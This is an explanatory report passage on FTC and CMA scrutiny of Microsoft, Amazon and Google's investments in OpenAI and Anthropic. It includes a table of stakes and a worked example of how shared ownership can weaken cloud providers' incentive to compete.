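The FTC staff report examined three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Together they involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. Its staff used confidential documents from all five companies and found several ways in which the partnerships tied them together:

- The cloud providers received large stakes in the developers and rights to some of their revenue.
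- The developers agreed to spend much of the investment on the provider's own cloud.
- Some providers received exclusive rights or a promise of equal treatment. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- Providers could receive sensitive information about the developers' technology, finances and customers.

FTC staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could help those providers build competing models. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

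The April 2026 amendment addressed one of these concerns by ending Microsoft's exclusivity. But Amazon's agreements with OpenAI that February resembled the earlier partnerships, combining an investment with a larger compute deal.

The CMA had also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it didn't qualify for a merger investigation. The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of it. The decision was only about whether UK merger rules applied, so it didn't settle whether the partnership was good for competition.

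The FTC report's effect on US policy is unclear. FTC staff wrote it under the Biden administration, and *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, describes its significance under President Trump as uncertain.

No competition authority appears to have commented publicly on OpenAI's October deal with Google. The CMA published its cloud update five days before the announcement. Merger authorities may have little to examine, because the companies announced no investment or change of control. A regulator could still look at how Google treats OpenAI's models compared with Gemini.

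### Do shared investments weaken competition?

The three largest cloud providers sell models from OpenAI and Anthropic, own shares in at least one of them and develop models of their own:

| Cloud provider | Investment in OpenAI | Investment in Anthropic | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 25% of the company | Owns a stake | MAI |
| Amazon | $50 billion agreed, including $35 billion with conditions | $8 billion by January 2025 | Nova |
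| Google | None announced | $2.55 billion by January 2025 | Gemini |

The Anthropic figures for Amazon and Google come from the FTC report, and either company may have invested more since.

These investments could weaken competition because a cloud provider loses less when a customer chooses a competitor that the provider partly owns. Suppose a company moves $100 of spending from Microsoft's own models to OpenAI's. At its average cloud margin, Microsoft loses $66 of gross profit. It may get back $20 through its revenue share. If OpenAI spends $48 on computing, it has $32 left, and Microsoft's quarter of that is worth $8. Microsoft would recover $28 of the $66, mostly through the revenue share. It would still have a reason to compete, but a weaker one than a company with no ties to OpenAI.

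A cloud provider that invests in a developer might also put less effort into its own models. In documents the FTC obtained, executives at one provider that had made such an investment agreed that spending twice on generative AI made little sense. If all three providers had followed that reasoning, customers would have fewer models to choose from.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all kept building models, and one provider told the FTC that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, which limits their ability to control it. The cloud companies' investments also helped OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing they might not otherwise have afforded, so customers may have more strong models.

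The evidence for continued competition is stronger, since all three providers sell models that compete with their own. But shared investments could affect which models they promote. For example, Google has put Claude in Antigravity and the Gemini agent but apparently hasn't yet added OpenAI's frontier models to them. Google's stake in Anthropic may be one reason, but Google had also been selling Claude for much longer than OpenAI's models.
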